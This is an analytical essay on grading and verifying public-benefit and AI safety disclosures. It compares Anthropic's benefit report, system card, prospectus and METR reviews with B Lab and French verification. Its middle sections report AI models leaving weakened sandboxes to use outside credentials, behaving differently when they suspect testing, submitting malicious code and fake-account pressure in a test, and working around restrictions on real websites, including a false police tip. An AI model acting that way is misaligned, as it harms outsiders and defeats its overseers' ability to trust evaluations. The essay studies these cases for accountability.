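It is also possible that companies with good reports are the ones that seek certification. Riso and colleagues cite De Luca and colleagues (2024), who found that certified Italian companies with better social and environmental performance disclosed more on their websites. B Lab certifies companies for good performance, so it may be selecting the ones that would have disclosed more anyway.

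Uncertified Minnesota companies that mentioned B Lab wrote more than companies that didn't, so certification alone can't explain the longer reports. These companies may have used B Lab's free questionnaire, which would have prompted them to cover more topics. Or founders who care about social impact may be more likely both to have heard of B Lab and to write long reports.

The best test would compare the same company's reports before and after certification, which Minnesota's nine years of filings make possible. This would rule out lasting differences between companies, such as the owners' values, as an explanation for better reports, but not other changes made around the time of certification. For example, a company might hire a sustainability manager who gets it certified in the spring and writes a much better report the following winter. The manager might have improved the report even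 without certification.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes research on voluntary frameworks for sustainability reporting. The researchers compared companies' disclosures before and after they adopted a framework, using companies that hadn't yet adopted one as a control group. They still warn that the results are associations and shouldn't be read as causal effects. The same caution seems right for certification in Minnesota.

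Customers can use the certificate as a guide to which reports are worth reading, whether or not certification is what makes those reports better. But a legislator considering compulsory certification needs to know whether it improves reports, because if good companies simply seek it out, forcing it on the others might achieve little.

### Twelve safety frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the 12 safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They wrote 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm promise that a company "will" do something than for a statement that it "may consider" doing it. They published the reasoning behind all 780 marks, with quotations from the frameworks,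 so readers can see where they disagree with a mark.

On protecting models from theft, for example, Amazon got the highest mark, 74%, for nearly three pages of measures that included specific encryption standards. xAI scored 0% because its framework contained only the statement that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which any company could have written regardless of its security.

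Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and because other industries have had decades to develop these practices. But most of the companies could do much better by adopting provisions their competitors already have. A company that copied the best one on each criterion would score a little over 50%.

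The frameworks were weakest at analyzing and evaluating risk. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not specify what chance of such harm would be too high. The companies also did badly at preventing a loss of control over their own models and at planning for unforeseen dangers, where none scored above 10%.

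None of the companies set a proper numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks. Outsiders could use such a target to settle arguments about whether a company had kept its word. If a company had promised to stay below 1% and an independent tester succeeded in 20 of 100 typical attempts, the company would have trouble claiming that it had met its target.

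SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third in the ranking with 24%. The researchers disclose SaferAI's involvement, and readers can check G42's marks against the published reasons. The top score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

### Two report cards for AI companies

Two other projects grade a wider range of information about AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. The average score was 40 out of 100, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), down from 58 in the previous edition.

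An average can fall because companies disclose less, because the criteria get harder, or because the list of companies changes. The two lowest scorers, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, got 14 each. Without them, the average would still have been only about 45.

In a longer article with the same title, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that xAI and Midjourney had disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. It concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives. The wide spread of scores is consistent with this. California's disclosure law has since taken effect, so a later edition could show whether legal duties narrow the spread.

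Companies can also raise their scores by cooperating. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that writes its own report can add facts it has never published, so a low score may partly reflect a refusal to cooperate.

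The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they disclose. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic scored highest with a C+, or 2.66 on the American scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+. This area covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

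These grades are harder to trace than SaferAI's. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It publishes the evidence and some of their comments, but a reader can't work out which facts produced a particular grade.

An average grade can rise even as the part that many outsiders care about most gets worse. Anthropic's safety framework received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and a B- in July 2026. In between, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and one expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade could be due to the framework's detail or its provision for external reviews of risk reports, both of which the experts praised, or to a new member on the panel.

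Letter grades can also make small changes look bigger. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which takes it below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ if scores aren't rounded. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table of grades and a C+ in the text.

The index's one overlap with benefit corporation law is that the Future of Life Institute treats a company's legal form, including PBC status, as evidence about its governance. But none of the 37 indicators covers benefit reports, so a PBC could get credit for its legal form without the experts considering how well it reports on its public benefit. By contrast, one indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

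### One rubric for a bakery and an AI company

The short rubric below can cover both kinds of claim. It gives one point for each of five features that help an outsider check a claim. The two example claims are invented.

The bakery writes in its benefit report: "In 2025 we gave 4,000 loaves to two food banks, according to their receipts. We had aimed for 5,000 but lost six weeks to a broken oven."

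The AI company writes in its system card: "In tests before release, Model X's filters blocked 97% of dangerous biology requests, up from 94% for our previous model."

| Feature | Bakery | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a figure that could be false | 1 | 1 |
| States the period or product it covers | 1 | 1 |
| Explains where the figure comes from | 1 | 0 |
| Compares it with a target or earlier result | 1 | 1 |
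| Admits a shortcoming | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** |

The AI company loses a point because it doesn't explain who wrote the dangerous requests or how many there were. A filter that blocks 97% of crude requests might block a much smaller share of requests written by an expert. The last point is debatable, because another grader might count the 97% success rate as disclosing a 3% failure rate and raise the total to 4. Stelling and colleagues had the same difficulty with ambiguous passages, so several researchers reviewed their marks.

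The company could get full marks by adding two sentences: "Three biologists wrote the 500 requests. Most of the ones that got through were disguised as vaccine research." The filters would work no better, but independent testers would know to start with disguised requests, even if the company added the sentences only to raise its score.

The totals don't reflect how much is at stake. The bakery scores higher, but a mistake in the AI company's claim could do far more harm.

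### What no rubric detects

Suppose the bakery gave away 400 loaves but its owner reported 4,000. The claim would still score 5. An honest competitor who wrote "we often give bread away, but we don't keep count" would score 1 for that admission. A rubric may therefore rank a complete, well-organized but false report above an honest one.

Outsiders could expose the false claim with a phone call because it mentions receipts from two food banks, while the honest competitor's claim gives them almost nothing to check. A rubric is therefore good at measuring whether a claim is precise enough to be proved false, but someone still has to call the food banks to find out whether it is true.

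Anthropic's contractor filters show what graders can miss. Anthropic came first in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, both published before the company disclosed the eleven-month gap in the filters. The experts were working mainly from public information, so they had not necessarily been careless. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

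A grader who looks at a single policy can also miss whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite committing to share test results. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. The researchers noticed this by comparing the draft, the final version and the test results, but their scores cover only the framework.

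Even a perfect mark may be weak evidence of how a company behaves. Anthropic got 100% for specifying how often it would test its models, because its policy set limits based on both elapsed time and computing power. It would have got the same mark whether or not it kept to those limits. A company could also score well with a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release, because the criteria cover whether a provision exists more than how good it is.

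Language models could make scores easier to inflate. A company could give a model the published criteria and have it redraft a report until the score stopped rising. A grader using a similar model might then give the report top marks, even though nothing at the company had changed. Graders could keep some criteria secret to prevent this, but then companies and readers couldn't check the grading.

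Researchers can also compare scores with facts from outside the reports. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to rate climate disclosures by 828 companies listed in the United States, including how specific they were and how ambitious their targets were. It then linked the ratings to other information about each company, including its emissions. A reader could use this comparison to spot a company that writes well about the climate while its emissions keep rising.

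AI safety has no measure as simple as tons of carbon dioxide. Counting incidents, such as cases in which a model broke out of a test environment, would make a company with good monitoring and honest reporting look worse than a careless one, because it would find and report more of them.

### Which comparisons are fair

The results of these studies look as if they could go in one ranking, but the scales have little in common.

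| Study | What it graded | Who scored it | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | All Minnesota benefit reports, 2016–2024 | A language model using a rubric | Five dimensions of quality | Certification increases length and quality |
| Riso and colleagues | 171 Italian benefit reports | The researchers | 0 to 1, mostly relative to other reports in the sample | Average 0.273 |
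| Stelling and colleagues | 12 AI safety frameworks | The researchers | 0 to 100%, against practices in high-risk industries | Median 18% |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosures by 13 AI companies | The index team | 0 to 100 | Average 40 |
| Future of Life Institute | Practices and disclosures of nine AI companies | Seven outside experts | F to A+ | F to C+ |

The scores of 0.273 for Italian benefit reports and 18% for AI safety frameworks are not directly comparable, because researchers scored the Italian companies against one another and the AI companies against a standard drawn from nuclear power and aviation. A safety framework also consists mostly of promises about the future, while a benefit report mainly covers the past year. System cards and risk reports are closer equivalents to benefit reports, but none of the three AI projects grades them separately.

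Rankings within one study are safer to rely on, as long as the gaps are large. Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% reflect a real difference between their frameworks, but Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. Rankings also depend heavily on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts evidence such as safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

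Comparing a company's scores over time is also fair if the graders keep the same rubric. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed for this reason. The Future of Life Institute kept most of its indicators between December 2025 and July 2026, but it added two on current harms, so score changes in that area are harder to interpret.

Graders of both benefit corporation reports and AI safety disclosures found that companies relied more on description than on numbers. The Italian reports were mostly qualitative, and eight of the 12 AI companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical risk thresholds. Outside checks were also rare in both groups, with only seven of the 171 Italian reports including an assurance statement. Both sets of results suggest that the quality of reporting depends heavily on choices the law leaves to the company. For example, Minnesota can make every benefit corporation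 file, but those that also seek certification file better reports.

To compare the two kinds of document directly, the same graders would have to apply one rubric to both. They would have to leave out criteria that suit only one kind, such as the Italian bonus for amounts of money or the AI criteria on model theft. They should also grade individual claims as well as whole documents, because a 200-page system card could outscore a ten-page benefit report just because it covers more topics. Anthropic would be a good place to start, since it publishes both kinds of document about the same business.

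## Anthropic's benefit report, safety reports and share prospectus compared

In autumn 2026, Anthropic described itself to the public in the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, to investors in the prospectus of 26 October, and to people who use or study its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in the system card of 9 November. The company had much the same facts available each time, but it chose different ones and stated them with different degrees of precision.

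### Five goals without dates

Anthropic's benefit report has twelve pages of self-assessment under its five pillars, then two pages of commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and an appendix. Anthropic's web page for the report gives each pillar a one-sentence goal. For technical safety, the goal is that powerful AI "can be developed and deployed without severe, irreversible harms". The others are that:

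- AI developers everywhere follow safe practices, and regulation enforces them;
- democracies hold the lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace;
- AI brings unprecedented economic growth, which lets every person pursue a good life;
- the benefits and opportunities of AI reach people everywhere.

Anyone can see that not all AI developers follow safe practices yet. This doesn't show that Anthropic had a bad year, because nobody expected it to get them all to do so by 2026. To judge a single year, a reader would need dated milestones, such as binding safety laws in three more countries by the end of 2027.

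It is also hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei distinguishes between outcomes the company directly controls and those for which it depends on partners. Anthropic controls how it tests its own models, but not whether a new safety law passes. If one does, Anthropic may have helped, argued for a weaker version or made no difference. Under the goal about democracies, Anthropic could also count a good year for its own sales as progress for the public, because it is an American company with Chinese competitors.

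Anthropic writes that the report "lays out how we define success", so the company sets its own standard, as Delaware law allows. The Trust's commentary is useful because the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But they choose most of the board, so they are partly judging their own appointees. Their commentary would count as assurance only if they had checked the report and given an opinion on its accuracy.

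### What the foreword counts

Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" and promises "concrete proof" of progress. For some of her examples, she names an organization that could confirm them. One is that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from as much as a full day. A journalist could ask the office whether this is true.

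An International Rescue Committee team in Burkina Faso used Claude to build dashboards from clinic registers. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases and a gap in maternity care. Clinics had seen over 6,000 women during pregnancy, but health workers had attended only 1,762 of their births.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's disclosures about public benefit describe effort more than results. That seems a little harsh, since a faster Ebola report is a result. The complaint fits the Burkina Faso example better. The team now knows that fewer than 30% of the women gave birth with a health worker present, and it is investigating why, but the foreword doesn't show that more women have done so since. A programmer could also have built dashboards from the same registers, though perhaps too slowly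 or expensively for the team.

Other examples are impossible to trace, such as the lawyer in India who started reading *Hamlet* with Claude's help. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The survey was very large, but it recorded the hopes of people who had already chosen the product. The people whose interests a Delaware company must report on could include a translator who has never used Claude but has lost work to it.

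The most impressive figure in the foreword is the more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws that defenders used Claude to find in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them". However, finding these flaws protects users only once they are fixed. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, covered a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, in which the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

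Together these make up about 15% of 33,000, if the ledger and the foreword cover the same flaws, which they may not. The gap could be justified, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and the volunteers who maintain free software can handle only so many reports. Still, the number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of public benefit, and it is probably much smaller.

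ABC News quotes Cornell professor Sarah Kreps as saying that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". Most of the foreword's examples are also good advertisements for Claude. But Anthropic has made at least one promise that costs its owners something, to give 5% or more of its stock to a public benefit fund. Outsiders could check whether the fund receives the shares, but they would still need to find out what good the money did.

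### How often Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox

The benefit report presents finding security flaws as a public good, while a system card also treats this skill as a danger because attackers can use it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2, the version for general use, therefore blocks requests for help breaking into systems.

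Early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop alone can't confirm this, because it could come from fewer false alarms or from a weaker filter. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many dangerous requests got through.

The card also covers what the model does when something stands in its way. A sandbox is a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from real systems during a test. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and watched whether the model would use credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports these results:

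| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% is large, but the last two models differ by only about two scenarios in every thousand. Kovacs's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is fair if the comparison is with Mythos 5, but someone already using Opus 5.5 would see almost no change.

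### Why test awareness weakens the figure

These results are useful mainly for predicting how the model will behave in real work. They are a poor guide if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own measure gives a lower figure. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews a transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with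 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The two percentages measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. cheema criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, or whether the change is for better or worse.

As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.2 never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, so all its violations happen in the scenarios it takes to be real. An overall rate of 3.1% then means a rate of 5.4% in those scenarios if it suspects a test 43% of the time (3.1 ÷ 0.57), or 77.5% if it suspects one 96% of the time (3.1 ÷ 0.04). A rate of 5.4% would still be far better than Mythos 5's 39%, but 77.5% could be much worse.

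The 77.5% is an extreme case. It is calculated by assuming that the model behaves perfectly when it suspects a test, and it uses the 96% from a different set of tests. Suspicion could also make the model behave worse in the sandbox than in real use, because a model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may be more willing to use a password it happens to find.

The UK institute has some evidence on this from a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model may not have believed this, but the result does not support the idea that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody could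 get hurt. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often commented that they were in a test, so their results are open to the same doubt as the 3.1%.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the problem. It listed among the limitations of its August risk report that test awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", and it accepts that Mythos 5.2's awareness makes real-world behavior harder to predict. It could help outsiders by splitting the 3.1% into separate rates for scenarios in which the model showed signs of suspicion and those in which it did not. Readers could trust the overall figure more if the two rates were similar, and if they differed widely, readers could see which was more worrying.

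### The prospectus and its 69,800 words of risk

A prospectus describes what investors are buying and what could go wrong. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Investors can sue over a false prospectus, so the company still has a strong reason to be careful.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, reports that the risks take up 69,800 of the prospectus's 240,000 words, or about 30%. They include catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and the concentration of power in the industry. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus treats these as risks to Anthropic and says little about the harm they would do to everyone else. It mentions once that people may rely too much on AI, and never mentions that they may lose skills because of it. It does acknowledge that human oversight can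 fail under pressure to improve productivity.

The word count is weak evidence in either direction. Mowshowitz describes such filings as "mostly repetitious boilerplate", so a long section on risk may not contain many separate warnings. The prospectus is written for investors, so its focus on them is unsurprising. Some of the harms that Chakravorti finds missing have little to do with Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people and the distress of a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content.

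Chakravorti's remedy is more persuasive than the word count. Anthropic would file a second document, a Public Risk Statement, about the harm its products cause to others. Among other things, Anthropic would have to state who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Unlike a goal about human flourishing, these are claims that an employee could show to be false.

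The statement would also fill a gap in Anthropic's reporting on gradual harms, such as doctors slowly losing their skills. Its risk reports cover catastrophes, and its system cards cover matters such as bias and users' wellbeing in conversations with the model. The benefit report would be an obvious place for gradual harms because Delaware law already requires it to cover the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic may therefore not need a new document if it is willing to include bad news in its benefit report.

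Mowshowitz objects instead that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger. By his account, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model that could replace all the company's researchers would cross a capability threshold. Anthropic is therefore asking investors to hope for something its safety policy treats as a serious danger.

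The November system card concludes that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing METR's estimate that AI has made research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The prospectus explains why Anthropic wants faster research, but an investor would have to read the safety documents or the commentary on them to learn about this dispute.

The prospectus may also affect what Anthropic discloses elsewhere. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns in it that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer could quote any precise figure in a system card, which gives Anthropic a reason to get its figures right but also to publish fewer of them.

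### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

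In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, so "minimal" is probably a fair description of the damage. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

This subject belongs under the benefit report's first pillar, whose goal is to avoid "severe, irreversible harms". A false tip that nobody acted on is neither severe nor irreversible. Anthropic could have a hundred such cases a year and still meet that goal as worded, even though each one is evidence that its models don't always respect limits.

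The safety documents do better because they connect incidents to a rating. In its September system card, Anthropic attributed August's change in the misalignment rating to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" about its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a test of whether the model would publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries where programmers download code. This is close to what Mythos 5 did in the UK test. The November card kept the rating at "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. But without a strict definition of "low", a reader can't tell how many more incidents would change the rating.

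Anthropic filed the prospectus 17 days after the October disclosure. If rogue agents count only as a possible cost to the company, the Philadelphia tip matters only if the city sues or customers leave. Investors may want that information, but the police can't use it to judge how likely another false tip is.

Anthropic also described such incidents in a letter to Congress. According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the letter explained cases of Claude hacking outsiders as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better. A faulty setup may well have given the model access to real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why the model attacked them. Anthropic's own safety documents cite such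 incidents as a reason for greater uncertainty about misalignment.

An outsider could notice that conflict without access to the company, by comparing what it told different audiences. Such comparisons would not catch a company that gave everyone the same false account. They work best when the documents have different authors and purposes, as a letter to lawmakers and a technical risk report usually do.

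### Three claims and four questions

The table applies the four questions to one claim from each document.

| Question | Benefit report: defenders used Claude to find over 33,000 serious flaws | System card: Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios | Prospectus: human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it precise enough to be false? | Yes | Yes | No |
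| Can someone outside management see the evidence? | Partly, through the public ledger and software maintainers | Only if Anthropic shares its test records | There is no specific evidence to look for |
| May that person publish? | Usually, once there is a fix | It depends on their agreement with Anthropic | Yes, but there is nothing to disprove |
| Does anything follow if it is false? | Mainly bad publicity | Bad publicity, and perhaps action under state law | Investors could sue over a false statement, but this one can hardly be false |

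The claim about security flaws is relatively easy to verify because people outside Anthropic hold so much of the evidence. A maintainer who receives a report can test whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. No single maintainer could check the total, though, and the phrase "before attackers could exploit them" is even harder to verify, since attackers don't announce which flaws they already know.

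The 3.1% is just as precise, but Anthropic designed the scenarios, ran them and counted the results. Another laboratory could build a similar sandbox and get 8%, and Anthropic could reply that its scenarios were harder. Outside testers examined Mythos 5.2 before its release, but they ran their own tests. METR (2026), for example, assessed the model's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

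The prospectus's warning that oversight "can fail" is the least checkable of the three, although it appears in the document with the most serious legal consequences. The warning is true of any kind of oversight, no matter how often it has failed. The prospectus is much more exact about money. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and an accountant with access to the company's books and bank records could check both figures.

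In its August risk report, Anthropic is more exact about oversight and states that researchers read about 50 flagged sessions each week. An employee with the monitoring logs could show whether that was true. If Anthropic put the same figure in its prospectus, along with the total number of sessions flagged, investors could judge how limited the oversight was and sue if the figures were false, though the company's lawyers would probably prefer the vaguer phrase "can fail".

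## Independent checking

An employee who could check Anthropic's claims about its monitoring depends on the company for a salary and probably can't publish the logs. An outside checker can do better if it has access to the evidence, the skill to understand it, independence from the company and the right to publish its findings.

Suppose a factory claims that its waste water is clean. A retired judge with full access to the site might not know where to take a sample. A chemist who sees only the factory's own lab results can't tell whether someone altered them. The owner's brother might take the samples competently, but the neighbors would have reason to doubt a clean result. An independent chemist bound by a secrecy agreement could find poison in the water but not be allowed to tell the neighbors.

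Skill is a bigger problem for AI than for waste water because the tests are so new. An AI agent combines a model with other software, called a harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who carefully tests only the model could therefore still underestimate what customers can do with it.

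### Benefit corporations that volunteer for a check

No US benefit corporation law requires an audit of the benefit report. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, an independent auditor must examine its annual financial statements, but no one has to examine its benefit report.

A company that wants an outside check can apply to B Lab for B Corp certification. Under the points system B Lab is replacing, the company filled in a long questionnaire about its workers, suppliers, customers and environmental effects, and needed at least 80 points out of 200. B Lab's analysts asked for documents to back some of the answers and corrected the score when the documents did not support them. The company had to repeat this process every three years.

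Customers of a certified company know that B Lab, an outside organization, has compared some of the company's claims with its records. But B Lab checks the questionnaire, and the company writes its benefit report separately. A certified bakery could give B Lab accurate payroll figures and then exaggerate its bread donations in the report. Certified companies tend to write better reports, though this may be partly because better companies apply for certification.

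B Lab has traditionally checked companies against a standard it wrote itself. It also owns the label and collects fees from the companies that carry it, so it loses income whenever it turns one away. Since September 2026, European Union consumer law has required whoever checks companies for a sustainability label to be independent of both the company and the label's owner. B Lab's traditional procedure would not meet that rule unless another organization did the checking.

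### How France verifies a mission

France makes outside verification a condition of the legal status. Under a 2019 law, a company can become a *société à mission*, or mission-driven company, which is roughly the French equivalent of a benefit corporation. The procedure works like this:

1. The company writes a purpose and one or more social or environmental objectives into its articles, and declares its new status to the commercial court registry.
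2. It sets up a mission committee, separate from its board, with at least one employee on it. The committee can demand any document it needs and reports to shareholders every year. A company with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead.
3. Management chooses an outside verifier, unless the articles give someone else that job. The verifier needs accreditation from the national accreditation body, Cofrac, and must follow rules on conflicts of interest.
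4. The verifier makes its first check within 18 months, or 24 for a small company, and normally returns every two years. It reads the committee's reports, questions the committee and the managers, compares results with targets, and can visit the company's sites.
5. It gives a reasoned opinion on whether the company has met its objectives. If it can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why.
6. The company attaches the opinion to the committee's report and keeps it on its website for at least five years.

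A company that receives a negative opinion can lose the right to call itself a *société à mission*.

This is much stronger than anything in Delaware's law. If a French bakery claimed to have given away 4,000 loaves, a verifier with a right to see its records would eventually compare that number with the receipts, and the public could read the verifier's opinion. The procedure is weakest at the start, because the company writes its own objectives and can choose easy ones, and its managers usually choose and pay the verifier.

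There is little evidence of the system's effect. The best-known case is the food company Danone, which adopted the status in June 2020. In March 2021, after pressure from investors, its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. The case illustrates how little the legal form protects a mission, but it provides almost no evidence about the verifiers because Danone's first verification was not yet due.

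The French procedure would also be hard to apply to Anthropic, because the company's broad goals have no targets for a verifier to check. The verifier would need staff who understood AI safety tests as well as accounts and receipts, and few accredited bodies are likely to have them.

### METR's review of the August risk report

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has the relevant skills and has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions, so the reviewers could see what Anthropic had withheld from the public.

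*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) best shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of mid-July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers report that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

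The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training methods. An argument based on a model's limits goes out of date quickly, because it weakens each time the model's abilities improve. Anthropic had released two newer versions of Mythos by mid-November.

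The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The risk may well be low, but failing to find a higher one is poor evidence of that unless the methods have been shown to detect it.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit these examples, since a detailed account of a monitoring failure could help someone repeat it. Still, the omissions made the company look better than the full evidence did, and only someone who had read the omitted examples could tell.

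Reviewers could not verify the internal report just by reading it. If Anthropic had miscounted the sessions its monitoring flagged, reviewers without access to the logs would probably have repeated the mistake.

Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the August report. Claude may have had good access and some of the skills a reviewer needs, but it was far from independent, because the question was whether people can trust Claude.

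### A missing answer counted as a no

An earlier review shows what a checker can find with a little more information. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative.

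METR also criticized the survey's small sample, the way it framed its questions and its lack of detailed response options. One answer matters more in a small sample than it would in a survey of thousands. METR also objected to Anthropic's logic in focusing on models that fully automate research, because a model could speed research up dangerously before reaching that point.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR then published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends the first to readers. This is good practice because a company can appear never to have made mistakes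 if it fixes them before anyone else sees them.

In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized the argument for it. METR may have honestly thought Anthropic was right for the wrong reasons, or it may have been reluctant to contradict a company it needs access from. Because METR publishes its reasons, other experts can at least examine them and decide.

### The terms of 15 October

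An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun working this way (*An update on independent evaluators*). Jurkovic and colleagues started their review before the announcement and did not have this access.

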